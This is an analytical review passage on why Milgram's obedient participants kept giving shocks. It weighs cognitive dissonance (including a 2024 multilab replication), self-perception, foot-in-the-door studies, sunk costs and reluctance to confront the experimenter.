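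On average, the obedient teachers recalled at least as much tension as those who quit. If their excuses had worked fully, they should also have calmed down. Perhaps they were still trying to reduce their dissonance when they reached the last switch.

### Turning against the victim

Two experiments from the same period tested whether people think less of someone after hurting him. In one, published in 1960, Keith Davis and Edward Jones had students listen to an interview with another student and then read him a harsh assessment of his personality. Some students felt they had a choice about doing this, and some expected to meet the other student afterwards, when they could explain that they hadn't meant it. Students' liking for their victim fell most when they felt they had chosen to insult him and didn't expect a chance to take it back.

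In 1964 David Glass published a similar experiment with electric shocks. He gave students false personality test results to raise or lower their opinion of themselves, then had them shock another person, again with more or less choice. The students who turned against the victim were those who thought well of themselves and felt they had chosen to shock him. Aronson's version of the theory would predict this, because these students had the most self-respect to protect.

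Contempt for a victim could, in principle, help drive escalation. *Mistreatment of an esteemed other as a consequence affecting dissonance reduction* describes an experiment based on the idea that misleading a colleague is unpleasant only to the extent that one likes him. If the same is true of giving shocks, a teacher who excuses his past shocks by coming to dislike the learner will also be less disturbed by the next one. He can then give a stronger shock, which needs a stronger excuse. But Davis and Jones, like Glass, measured liking after the harm was over and didn't then ask anyone to do something worse.

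Milgram's teachers did remark on how stupid and stubborn the learner was, as these experiments would predict. But there is a simpler explanation for some of these remarks. The learner got most of the answers wrong on an easy-looking test, so someone who had only watched might have thought him stupid too. To separate the two explanations, Milgram would have needed to compare the teachers' ratings of the learner with those of observers who had not shocked him. The teachers could also expect to see the learner at the end of the session and tell him that they had only been following instructions. In Davis and Jones's experiment, people with that sort of opportunity had less need to disparage their victim.

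### Watching oneself act

Daryl Bem, a social psychologist, argued in the 1960s that one could explain the dissonance experiments without assuming that the participants felt any discomfort. According to his theory of *self-perception*, people often work out their own attitudes much as an onlooker would, from their behavior and its circumstances. An onlooker who sees a student praise a dull task for twenty dollars learns nothing about the student's opinion. If the payment is one dollar, the onlooker may conclude that the student liked the task, and Bem thought that the student draws the same conclusion about himself. When Bem described the 1959 experiment to people, their guesses about the students' ratings followed the real pattern.

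Burger's suggestion that teachers may come to see themselves as people who give shocks applies self-perception theory, which psychologists have also used to explain the effect of small requests. Self-perception can operate even at the start of the shock panel, before anything unpleasant has happened to cause dissonance. But like dissonance theory, it applies less well to people under orders. An onlooker who sees a scientist telling the teacher to continue can explain the teacher's behavior by the order, and so can the teacher. Both theories therefore predict that people will change their attitudes more when they act freely, so an experiment that varies only choice can't distinguish between them.

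Discomfort can, at least in principle, distinguish dissonance theory from Bem's self-perception theory. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave students an inactive pill before they wrote an essay against their own views. Students who expected the pill to make them tense changed their opinions very little, presumably because they blamed it for the tension the essay had caused. Bem's theory can't explain this result. In 1977 Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed that self-perception applies to actions a person finds broadly acceptable and dissonance to those he doesn't. On the shock panel, self-perception would then apply to the first few switches and dissonance would begin somewhere further up.

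Self-perception is unlikely to be the full explanation, because participants in Milgram's laboratory sweated and trembled. But people also tremble when they hear someone scream or have to argue with a scientist, and neither reaction requires conflict about their own actions. The pill experiment suggests that a teacher who blamed his tension on the experimenter would have had less reason to change his mind about the shocks.

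### The 2024 replication

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) was the largest test of the theory up to that time. The researchers based it on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had 10 students in each group and found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. In the replication, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them. The researchers fixed the design and analysis, and outside experts approved both, before anyone collected data.

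In most laboratories, the students read that their university was considering a large increase in tuition fees. Two groups wrote arguments for the increase. The researcher told one of these groups that taking part was "completely up to you" and had them sign a form that repeated this, but simply told the other to begin. A third group, also given a free choice, wrote about other policies the university might look into.

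| Average answer | Argued for the increase, free choice | Argued for the increase, told to begin | Wrote about other policies, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the increase afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
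| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The students noticed the difference in choice, but it had no effect on their opinions. The first two groups differed by 0.03 standard deviations, opposite to the predicted direction, and the data rule out anything but a tiny effect. Arguing against one's own view did shift opinions, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, whether or not the student felt free to refuse.

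Choice did seem to affect whether students followed instructions. Of those arguing for the increase, 11 percent of the free-choice group failed to write the essay as asked, compared with 6 percent of those who were simply told to begin. Many earlier studies had excluded such students, which can inflate the result because people with the strongest opinions are the most likely to resist. Vaidis and colleagues kept them in the main analysis. When they excluded these students as a check, choice still made no difference to the result.

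Defenders of the method replied that the manipulation had been too weak. Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that the students who were told to begin still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so these students may also have felt enough dissonance to change their minds. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024), by Pauer, Linne and Erb, reanalyzed the data by how free each student had felt rather than by group. Students who had argued for the increase became more favorable to it only if they reported feeling very free.

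Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group had felt even freer than the replication's, and the original researchers had interpreted all nine as support for the theory. They also warned that the reanalysis was correlational. Students with strong opinions may both feel less free when they argue the other side and be harder to persuade, which would produce the same pattern without any dissonance.

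Their most damaging evidence comes from 104 earlier studies that used essays and varied how much choice people had. These studies averaged fewer than 17 people per condition, but by their calculation, detecting a typical effect in social psychology would take 86. None of the studies was preregistered. The pill experiment had 10 students per condition, and the 1977 experiment behind the division between self-perception and dissonance had 8. The experiments on belittling victims are not among the 104, but they relied on the same contrast between free and forced action, so their findings about choice now look less secure too.

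The replication has not disproved dissonance theory. In their more recent overview, Buttlar and colleagues, who include Vaidis, conclude that the method needs revision and recommend others that do not depend on choice. One is to study people who care about animals but eat meat, and who may tell themselves that the animals don't really suffer. A 2024 replication with a registered plan supported this line of work. Eating meat is closer to the teacher's situation than writing an essay about fees, because it involves a victim. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* proposes using the data from the 39 laboratories to test whether the effect depends on how people define themselves, which bears on Aronson's version of the theory.

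If choice doesn't matter, as this result suggests, teachers may have felt dissonance even though the experimenter was ordering them to continue. The conflict between self-justification and obedience to orders is then less serious. But the result may not carry over to Milgram's experiments. The students who were told to begin received a polite instruction to write for five minutes, which was much milder than the experimenter's prods, and many of them still felt fairly free.

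In other respects, the replication weakens the explanation. Students who had argued for higher fees still strongly opposed them, rating them 2.6 out of 9. A teacher whose attitude shifted by a similar amount would still think the shocks were wrong. Small shifts might add up over thirty switches, but the students wrote only one essay, so the experiment can't show whether they do. The students may also have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments, as Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge. A teacher reads out word pairs and presses switches, but nobody asks him to argue for shocking people.

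The measures of discomfort only partly fit Milgram's account. Students who argued against their own views did feel worse, which counts against explaining the results purely by self-perception. But among the free-choice students who argued for the increase, those who felt worst ended up supporting it least. If discomfort drives people to justify themselves, one might expect them to support it most. The order of the questions could explain this, since the students reported their feelings after giving their opinions, and those who had already changed their minds may have felt better by then.

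Milgram's data have a similar weakness. He did not ask teachers how painful the shocks had been or how tense they had felt until the session was over, so their answers could as easily have been a result of continuing as a reason for it. A better test would be to ask teachers partway up the shock panel what they thought of the learner and the shocks, and then check whether those who had started to make excuses went further than the rest.

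## The foot-in-the-door effect

Psychologists have used favors far more often than electric shocks to study whether one act leads to the next. In a typical study, people get a small request, such as to answer a few questions, and later a much larger one. Researchers then measure how much the small request changes the number of people who agree to the large one. The comparison with Milgram's shock series helps explain obedience only if this foot-in-the-door effect is reliable and would also occur under the conditions in his laboratory.

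### Questions about soap

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser of Stanford University published the first two experiments in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). In the first, they telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, with a request they expected most of the women to refuse. The caller, supposedly from a consumers' group, asked whether five or six men could spend about two hours in the house going through the cupboards to list every household product.

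One group of women received only this call. The caller had also phoned the other three groups three days earlier. In that first call, the caller asked two of the groups to answer eight questions about the soaps they used. The caller then asked one group the questions, but in the other just thanked the women who agreed and said the organization was still signing people up. The caller told the last group about the organization without asking for anything.

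| First call | Women who agreed to the visit | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Request to answer questions, then the questions | 19 of 36 | 52.8 |
| Request to answer questions, but no questions | 12 of 36 | 33.3 |
| Description of the organization only | 10 of 36 | 27.8 |
| No first call | 8 of 36 | 22.2 |

Hearing about the organization beforehand made little difference, so the women in the first group were probably not just responding to a familiar voice. Agreeing to answer questions without answering any had only a slightly larger effect. Doing the small favor seems to have mattered more than agreeing to do it. This is relevant to Milgram's teachers because they had given the earlier shocks, not just agreed to give them.

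These percentages include the women who refused the first request, about a third of those who received it, none of whom later agreed to the visit. Of the roughly 24 women who answered the soap questions, 19, or nearly 80 percent, accepted the visit. The group without a first call must also have included women who would have refused the soap questions. If they made up a third of that group and would all have refused the visit too, the 8 women who agreed came from the remaining 24. The fair comparison for the first group's figure would then be about 33 percent, not 22 percent.

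### A sign in the front yard

In the second experiment, Freedman and Fraser sent people door to door to ask residents to put up a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign. The visitors showed residents a photograph in which the sign hid much of the front of a house.

Two weeks earlier, someone else had asked most of these residents for a small favor, either displaying a three-inch sign or signing a petition. Both the signs and the petitions were about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. The second visitor did not know which request a resident had received and acted as if there had been no earlier visit.

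| Small request | Residents who agreed to the large sign | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Small sign about safe driving (same issue, same kind of act) | 19 of 25 | 76.0 |
| Petition about safe driving (same issue, different act) | 11 of 23 | 47.8 |
| Small sign about California's beauty (different issue, same kind of act) | 10 of 21 | 47.6 |
| Petition about California's beauty (different issue, different act) | 9 of 19 | 47.4 |
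| None | 4 of 24 | 16.7 |

Residents who had been asked to sign a petition about California's beauty were nearly three times as likely to accept the large sign as those who had received no earlier request, even though the petition had nothing to do with traffic and did not involve displaying anything. Freedman and Fraser therefore doubted that the small favor worked by strengthening people's views on road safety. It couldn't have worked by creating a bond with the first person who asked, either, because a stranger made the second request. The researchers suggested that people who agree to a small request may come to see themselves as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing", someone who helps strangers and acts on what he believes in. Bem soon developed this idea into his theory of self-perception.

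Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, points out that even the least similar requests both asked people to support a public cause. The experiment can't show how different two requests could be before the first stopped making people more likely to agree to the second. It also can't settle whether similarity matters. The group with the most similar requests agreed most often, but Seligman, Miller and colleagues (1976), in *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity*, compared requests on the same issue with requests on different issues and, according to Burger, found no difference in compliance.

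Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a post on the textbook publisher's psychology blog, questions whether this experiment shows a foot-in-the-door effect, because its percentages include people who refused the small request. A resident who refused the petition and then accepted the large sign was obviously not trying to be consistent with an earlier agreement. But excluding everyone who refused the small request would be worse, because it would remove the least cooperative residents from four of the groups but not from the fifth, making the technique look effective even if it did nothing.

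### Later experiments and the average effect

Many researchers then used the technique to raise money. In Toronto, Patricia Pliner and colleagues asked people to wear something that publicized a cancer campaign, and the next day these people were nearly twice as likely to give money as people who had not been asked. Joseph Schwarzwald and colleagues got more donations for a disabled people's social club from people they had asked two weeks earlier to sign a petition for it. Peter Reingen showed that the technique could work within a single conversation. University students were more likely to give to a heart charity if he had first asked them a few survey questions about it.

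Reviewers who combined the results of such experiments found weaker effects. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed the first fifteen years of research and concluded that the effect was real but small, and that nearly half of the studies had found no effect or one in the wrong direction. In *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), James Dillard, John Hunter and Michael Burgoon calculated that even under the best conditions, the correlation between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one was 0.17. Edward Fern and colleagues also found small effects in a 1986 review for a marketing journal.

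If half of all the people in an experiment agree to the large request, a correlation of 0.17 means that 58.5 percent agree after a small request and 41.5 percent agree without one. A difference of that size is useful to a charity. The correlations were higher in the two studies that made the technique famous, at 0.32 in the soap experiment and 0.59 for the most successful group in the sign experiment, so those studies are a poor guide to how strong the effect usually is.

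The average also puts a rough limit on how much a single foot-in-the-door effect could contribute to obedience. In the 1963 experiment, 65 percent of the teachers went to the end. If an effect of 0.17 contributed to that figure, nearly half of the teachers would still have gone to the end without it. The gradual series would have to be much more powerful than the usual pair of requests to account for most of the obedience.

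### Giving blood

Asking people to give blood is a harder test of the effect than asking them to give small change to a charity, which few people much mind doing. Foss and Dempsey (1979), in *Blood Donation and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, reported three attempts to recruit donors in student dormitories. In the first, Red Cross volunteers asked students to put a poster on their door, then asked them to give blood immediately, three days later or five days later. In the other two, the small request was to answer some questions, display a poster or recruit four friends as donors.

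| Experiment | Agreed after an earlier request | Agreed without one |
|---|---|---|
| First, in person | 27 of 50 (54%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Second, by telephone | 21 of 80 (26%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Third, in person | 38 of 95 (40%) | 11 of 36 (31%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Actual donations offered little more support. In the first experiment, 26 percent of each group gave blood, and in the second almost nobody did. In the third, students who had displayed a poster gave blood more often than the control group. However, nearly half of those students had given blood before, a larger share than in any other group, and previous donors were much more likely to donate.

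Foss and Dempsey concluded that the technique does not work for blood donation, because a slight change in how people see themselves is too weak to overcome their reluctance. This goes somewhat beyond their data, since they had only about 31 people per condition, and the groups that received an earlier request agreed at least slightly more often in all three experiments. The results are consistent with either no effect or the small effect that reviewers found elsewhere. Foss and Dempsey were more interested in whether the technique was worth a blood bank's trouble, and for that purpose a small effect is nearly the same as none.

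Their result matters for Milgram's experiments because many teachers plainly found it hard to give strong shocks. If doing a small favor does little to make people tolerate a needle, giving a mild shock may do little to make them tolerate hurting someone. But these students faced a big jump from displaying a poster to giving blood, and the shock panel has no such jump.

### Repeating the original experiment

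Malgorzata Gamian-Wilk and Dariusz Dolinski repeated the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and 2013. They report in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* that the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013. Overall compliance also fell over the decade. They note that nobody has since obtained an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's.

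They relate these results to how closely the procedure resembles everyday life. People who have dealt with many salespeople and telephone surveys may recognize a harmless opening question as the first step toward a larger request. If so, the technique depends on people not expecting that request. Milgram's teachers could see all thirty switches from the beginning, so they knew what the experimenter would ask for, but because they did not expect the learner to protest, they did not know what it would be like to comply.

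A change in public attitudes toward strangers' requests can't be the full explanation, because the opposite technique still worked in a recent replication. In the *door-in-the-face* technique, someone makes an extreme request, expects a refusal, and then asks for what they really want. *Does Social Psychology Persist Over Half a Century* repeated a 1975 experiment on another continent and found similarly high compliance. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon had put the average effect of this technique at 0.15, almost the same as for the foot-in-the-door. A request can become more acceptable after either a larger or a smaller one, so an increase in compliance does not by itself show that people are trying to be consistent with their earlier behavior.

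### Why the effect sometimes reverses

In a 1999 review, Burger argued that these results are uneven because a first request sets off several psychological processes at once, some of which make people more likely to agree to the second request and some less. The overall effect depends on which are stronger in the situation.

People who have done a small favor may conclude that they are helpful, or may want to behave consistently. According to Burger, the technique works best when people carry out the first request instead of only agreeing to it, when the first request takes some involvement, and when the second continues what they have started. Telling people that they are generous, or that they are supporters of the cause, also helps.

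But a second request can also feel like pressure, and people may refuse it to protect their freedom, a response psychologists call *reactance*. They may also refuse because they feel they have already done their share, or because they learn that hardly anyone agrees to such requests.

Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, tested two of these conditions together. After people had agreed to a small request, they received the larger one either immediately or two days later, and from either the same person or a different one. In three of the four combinations, people agreed more often than a control group that received only the large request. When the same person asked again immediately, they agreed less often than the control group.

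This helps explain why Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon found in their review that the delay between the requests made no difference on average. Chartrand and colleagues suggest that an immediate second request is a problem mainly when it comes from the person who has just received a favor. Even then, it isn't always a problem. Reingen's survey questions worked even though a request for money followed immediately. In Foss and Dempsey's first experiment, 11 of 20 students agreed to give blood when the volunteer asked right after handing over the poster, about the same rate as in the control group.

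People also differ in how much they care about consistency. In the second experiment in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, researchers reminded some of the 178 students how helpful they had been earlier. The reminder made the technique work among students who valued consistency, but among those who placed little value on it, students who had helped before became less likely to help again. Psychologists who average over both groups may find almost no effect even though the first request influenced most of the people in them.

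A teacher in Milgram's laboratory got a reminder every time the learner made a mistake, because he had to announce the new voltage. If the same difference between people applied there, the reminder would have kept some teachers going and pushed others further toward quitting. Milgram did not measure how much his teachers valued consistency, so nobody can check this against his results.

### More than two requests

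In nearly all foot-in-the-door research, people face just two requests. A 1976 experiment by Clive Seligman, Malcolm Bush and Kenneth Kirsch came closer to a graded series by varying the length of a first telephone survey before asking people to take part in a longer one. People were more likely to agree to the second survey when the first had been longer. Each participant still received only two requests, but the result suggests that a small favor may prepare people poorly for a large one, and that a moderate favor may work better.

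Goldman, Creason and McCall tested the effect of an intermediate step in 1981, using a procedure they called two-feet-in-the-door. When they made a moderate request between the small one and the large one, more people agreed to the large request than after a small request alone. This result comes closer than any other in the research on favors to showing that adding steps increases compliance.

Neither result is very secure. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon compared many studies and did not find that larger first favors worked better in general. Foss and Dempsey's results with students were also inconsistent. In their second experiment, more students agreed after being asked to recruit four friends than after answering routine questions (31 against 20 percent), but in their third, fewer did (31 against 43 percent).

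Even the two-feet procedure has only three requests, and thirty would not necessarily work ten times as well. The first favor might change how a person sees himself and the next ten might add nothing, or each request might irritate him more until he refuses.

### From favors to shocks

Milgram's procedure differs from a typical foot-in-the-door experiment in several ways. The table shows how each difference should influence the effect, based on the research on favors.

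| | Typical foot-in-the-door experiment | Milgram's experiment | Expected change in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of act | Helps a good cause | Hurts someone, supposedly for science | Weaker |
| Time and person | Often days apart, often a new person | One session, same experimenter | Weaker, perhaps reversed |
| How the person asks | Polite request | Order | Weaker |
| Reward | Usually none | $4.50 for coming | Slightly weaker, if at all |
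| First act | Sometimes only a promise | Always carried out | Stronger |
| Link between acts | Often a new task | More of the same task | Stronger |
| Gap between acts | Large | Small | Probably stronger |
| Number of steps after the first | One | 29 | Unclear |

The most important difference may be that the shocks are harmful. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon concluded that the technique needs a prosocial topic, one that benefits other people or society. A person who signs a petition for a good cause can like the self-image that results, and doing a second favor is consistent with it. Giving shocks does not obviously create a self-image that anyone would want to maintain.

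But the teacher might not have seen his task as hurting someone. If he saw himself as a volunteer for science, the early shocks could have made him feel more like a helpful participant, and the foot-in-the-door effect might have worked normally for a while. It should then have weakened once the learner protested, since the teacher could no longer be helpful to both the experimenter and the learner.

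Small favors are also harmless, which limits what studies of them can show about self-justification. Someone who has signed a petition to keep California beautiful has nothing to excuse, and he can then refuse a huge sign in his yard without implying that signing was wrong, whereas a teacher who refuses to give a shock may well imply that giving the last one was wrong. Research on favors can therefore support the general claim that one act of compliance makes another more likely, but not the specific claim that people go on in order to avoid condemning themselves.

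The result also does not fit Gilbert's argument that people carry on because they never reach a breakpoint. The large sign was plainly a different request from the petition, so the residents had an obvious point at which to refuse, and many agreed anyway. The petition therefore did not work by making the next step hard to notice.

#### One experimenter, one session

The same experimenter stayed with the teacher throughout and asked for each shock within moments of the last. This resembles the combination that backfired in Chartrand and colleagues' study. If the teacher had seen each shock as a new favor, he should have grown tired of granting them.

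He may instead have seen them all as parts of the one lesson he had agreed to at the start. Burger's finding that the technique works better when the second request continues the first would then apply, and he might not feel he had done his share until the lesson was finished. But in that case, much of his obedience would come from his initial promise. A teacher who had made that promise could be just as likely to continue on a panel with five large steps as on one with thirty small ones.

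#### Orders and requests

According to self-perception theory, a teacher who can attribute his behavior to an order learns less about himself from that behavior. Foss and Dempsey considered a similar explanation for their failure to produce the foot-in-the-door effect. The students may have felt that anybody would put up a poster for the Red Cross, and so learned nothing about themselves from doing it. Payment can have the same result, and Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon found that the technique's success depended on whether people received an incentive with the first request. Milgram's $4.50 was at most a weak incentive, because teachers did not have to give shocks to receive it.

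When a stranger makes a request, reminding people that they are free to refuse makes them more likely to agree. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* combines 52 experiments on this reminder, with 19,528 people in total. The reminder raised compliance by 0.44 standard deviations. Milgram's experimenter did the opposite and told reluctant teachers that they had no other choice.

In a laboratory, an order may still be at least as effective as a request. In the 2024 dissonance replication, students given a free choice followed the instructions less often than those who were told to begin. A researcher can lose some authority by admitting that people can refuse, while a stranger asking for bus fare has none to lose. Orders may therefore have produced a great deal of obedience in Milgram's laboratory while leaving little room for a foot-in-the-door effect.

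#### Thirty switches

A long series of shocks could strengthen the effect if each shock changed the teacher a little more, but it also gives him more chances to refuse. The Palo Alto residents had to agree to the large sign only once, whereas a fully obedient teacher had to press 29 more switches after the first.

If a teacher continues with probability *p* at each of these switches, his chance of reaching the end is *p* to the power of 29. At *p* = 0.95, that chance is only about 23 percent. For 65 percent of teachers to reach the end, as in the 1963 experiment, *p* has to be about 0.985. The real refusals clustered around the learner's protests, so no single probability describes every switch. Still, the calculation shows that a graded series must increase people's willingness to continue by enough to outweigh the extra opportunities to stop. The extra step in Goldman's experiment apparently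 did this, but it was only one step, and the requests did not hurt anyone.

#### What kind of first act matters

If an unrelated favor, such as signing the petition about California's beauty, can make people more compliant, the teacher's earlier cooperation might have mattered more than his earlier shocks. Before the main run, he had answered an advertisement, come to the laboratory, accepted his role and practiced the routine.

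An experiment could test whether people keep obeying because they have already cooperated or because they want to justify having hurt someone. Some teachers would do a series of harmless tasks for the experimenter, such as sorting word lists, others would give mild shocks, and a control group would do neither. The experimenter would then ask everyone to give the same strong shock. If earlier cooperation matters, the first two groups should obey about equally often, and more often than the control group. If people are justifying the harm they did, only those who gave mild shocks should obey more often than the control group. Greater obedience after mild shocks would not prove self-justification, because the similarity of the tasks could also explain it, but equal obedience in the first two groups would be hard to reconcile with self-justification.

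## Other reasons a person might keep going

Besides guilt and a habit of cooperating, several things could have kept a teacher at the shock generator. He might get used to the shocks, or hate to see the lesson go to waste. He might find it too awkward to defy the experimenter, or never stop to think. Someone who felt no guilt could keep going for any of these reasons, so they are alternatives to self-justification as explanations of the same results.

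### Getting used to the shocks

People judge how large something is partly by comparing it with what came just before, an effect psychologists call *contrast*. A 300-volt shock seems like a small increase after 285 volts and a very large one after 15. In *habituation*, people respond less to something as it keeps happening, as when those who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. Contrast makes it easier to keep going only if the steps are small, but people could habituate even if every shock were 150 volts.

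An experiment could separate these processes from self-justification by having a volunteer sit beside the teacher for the first 20 shocks and then take his place. The volunteer would have heard the same voltages and cries, so his alarm should have faded about as much, but he would not have hurt anyone. If he pressed the next switch as readily as the original teacher would have, we would not need self-justification to explain his behavior.

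In the 1963 version of Milgram's experiment, the learner was silent until he pounded on the wall, so the teacher could get used to pressing switches but not to another person's pain. The pounding should have alarmed the teacher, but most of the men gave the next shock. In the voice version, the learner cried out repeatedly, but his cries got worse, which should have slowed any habituation. Contrast may have made the rising numbers on the panel seem less alarming, but it can't explain why people ignored a sudden protest.

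Fading alarm is also hard to reconcile with the teachers' distress, since those who finished recalled at least as much tension as those who quit. Navarick, in *Historical Psychology and the Milgram Paradigm*, proposes nearly the opposite process. In his model, teachers come to associate the laboratory with distress as the shocks continue, until they reach a point of decision. Those who quit do so to escape their own distress, not to help the learner. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of Milgram's sessions that fits this model better than it fits habituation. Most of the people who ended the experiment had already needed prods to continue, so their earlier unease had apparently not worn off.

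### Not wanting to waste what came before

A *sunk cost* is money, time or effort that a person has already spent and cannot recover. Economists think it should not affect what he does next, because he has lost it whatever he decides. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested whether it does by selling season tickets to a university theater, in random order, at the full price of $15 or at a discount of $2 or $7.

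Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. The difference had disappeared by the second half of the season. The evidence is fairly weak because each group had fewer than 20 people and the result only just reached statistical significance. It is also odd that saving $2 had as much effect as saving $7.

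Arkes and Blumer got much clearer results from questionnaires. They asked students to imagine running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar when a competitor began selling a better one. When the company had already invested $10 million and finished 90 percent of the work, 41 of 48 students said they would pay to complete it. When the work had not started and would cost $1 million, only 10 of 60 said they would go ahead.

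Arkes and Blumer think people continue because stopping would seem wasteful. A teacher with this worry would think that stopping now would mean the learner had suffered for nothing. He might also be justifying himself, but he could have the same worry if someone else had given the earlier shocks. Arkes and Blumer mention a similar argument from the Vietnam War, when some people opposed ending the fighting before victory because the lives already lost would have been wasted. People who had no part in sending the soldiers could believe this too.

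They also gave students a version of the airline problem about Acme, a company the students had no connection to. Of 58 students, 37 thought Acme should finish the plane, while only 2 of 37 favored starting one. The earlier investment therefore raised support by 58 percentage points, compared with 69 points when students imagined being the company's president. Personal responsibility may have increased the effect, but most of the effect remained without it.

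Self-justification is even harder to use as an explanation for animals' behavior. *Sunk cost fallacy*, an entry in an online guide to behavioral economics, cites a 2018 study suggesting that mice and rats are also sensitive to sunk costs once they have decided to pursue a reward. These animals presumably have no self-image to protect when they keep waiting for food.

#### Why one more loss may seem small

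Arkes and Blumer describe another explanation, which they take from the economist Richard Thaler. It relies on *prospect theory*, in which people feel each additional loss less than the one before. Suppose a man has a free ticket to a football game, but there is a blizzard. He would gain *g* from watching the game and lose *c* by going out in the snow, and these exactly cancel out. If *v* is the value he places on a gain or loss, then:

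*v*(*g*) + *v*(−*c*) = 0

His friend has paid *p* for a ticket. If the friend stays home, his result is *v*(−*p*). If he goes, it is *v*(*g*) + *v*(−(*c* + *p*)). Because a loss hurts less when added to another loss, *v*(−(*c* + *p*)) is less bad than *v*(−*c*) + *v*(−*p*). So the friend prefers to go, even though the man with the free ticket doesn't care either way.

A teacher who counted the harm he had already done as a loss might feel that one more shock added little to it, even if he did not try to justify the earlier shocks.

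#### Staw's investment experiment

The psychologist Barry Staw tested self-justification more directly in a 1976 paper, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. Business students played an executive splitting research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division would get the first $10 million, while others learned that someone else had chosen. All of them then read that the chosen division had since done either well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two.

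Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it turn out badly gave the same division about $13 million on average, compared with between $8 million and $9.5 million in the other three groups. Psychologists call this *escalation of commitment*, putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it earlier. A dislike of waste alone would not explain the difference, because it should not depend on who made the first choice.

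But students who chose a division presumably thought it was the better one, and bad results might not have changed their minds. The finding has also been hard to reproduce. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a failed attempt from 2021 and a mixed one from 2022. Dunegan studied the problem in a working organization and found conditional support for the advice that someone other than the original decision-maker should decide whether a project continues.

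A failing division might recover. The teacher's equivalent would be finishing the lesson, since the experimenter had told him to continue until the learner knew every pair, but this became impossible once the learner stopped answering. Yet of the 31 men in the 1963 experiment who went past 315 volts, where the learner made his last sound, 26 gave every remaining shock. They could not have been trying to save the lesson, though they may still have wanted to give the experimenter his data.

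### Owing it to the experimenter

Milgram thought the teacher's relationship with the experimenter was a powerful reason to continue. He drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who argued that people on any social occasion share an understanding of what is happening and who everyone is. A man who presents himself as a competent scientist expects others to treat him as one, and they feel obliged to do so. The teacher could not refuse to continue without rejecting the experimenter's claim to be competent, however tactful the refusal.

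Milgram believed that teachers were afraid of seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they stopped, and that some did not want to hurt the experimenter's feelings. He suggested that anyone who found these concerns trivial beside a man's screams should try greeting a respected older professor by his first name, to feel how hard it is to break even a small social rule.

Such fears may explain why teachers who already believed they were doing wrong kept going. One man told the experimenter, "I'm not going to kill that man in there", but continued to obey.

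Some teachers spared the learner without arguing with the experimenter. When he left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of teachers finished, and several told him they were raising the voltage while they kept using the weakest shock. They seem to have thought the orders were wrong but wanted to avoid telling him. If they had been trying to convince themselves that the stronger shocks were acceptable, they would have had no reason to lie about using the weakest one.

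Milgram also observed that almost all of a teacher's tension disappeared once he disobeyed. This makes sense if he was dreading the confrontation. It is more surprising if stopping meant admitting that everything he had done was bad, although relief at no longer hurting anyone might have outweighed the guilt.

#### Recent work on confrontation

Grzyb and Dolinski report that R. Künstler divided Milgram's conditions by whether a teacher had to confront the experimenter directly in order to stop. On average, 54.61 percent of teachers finished when stopping required a confrontation, and only 11.25 percent when it did not. Milgram used the same thirty-switch panel throughout, so the size of the steps cannot account for this difference. But he never varied the need for a confrontation on its own. For example, when the experimenter left the room, the teacher could stop without confronting him,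 but also had nobody watching.

Tomasz Grzyb described the teacher's position to Medical Xpress (2024) as an *avoidance-avoidance conflict*, a choice between two things a person wants to avoid. The teacher did not want to hurt the learner, but he also did not want to harm the experimenter, who had apparently put time into the study and hoped for useful data.

Doliński and Grzyb (2024), in *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity*, tested this idea with four groups of 40 people. They varied whether the teacher was in the same room as the experimenter and whether he was in the same room as the learner. People obeyed more when the experimenter was in the room and less when the learner was. We would expect this if teachers were choosing whom to harm, but an experimenter in the room can also just apply more pressure.

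In a 2025 experiment, Grzyb and Dolinski had some participants spend about eight minutes teaching the learner before testing him. The sessions ended at 150 volts. Of the 40 who had taught him, 9 refused to go that far, compared with 4 of the 40 who only tested him. That difference could easily be due to chance, but those who had taught him also needed significantly more prods to continue. They may have felt closer to him, or more responsible for his mistakes.

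The teacher's promise to help was the same at every switch. The small increases in shock therefore matter to an explanation based on obligation only if, as Ross and Nisbett suggested, they leave him without a good reason to give the experimenter for stopping now.

### Never stopping to decide

A teacher could continue without deciding to, because the routine led from each shock to the next and the experimenter never set aside a moment for him to consider stopping. This inertia requires neither guilt nor loyalty, so it should work just as well on a panel of thirty harmless buttons, where he would have nothing to justify.

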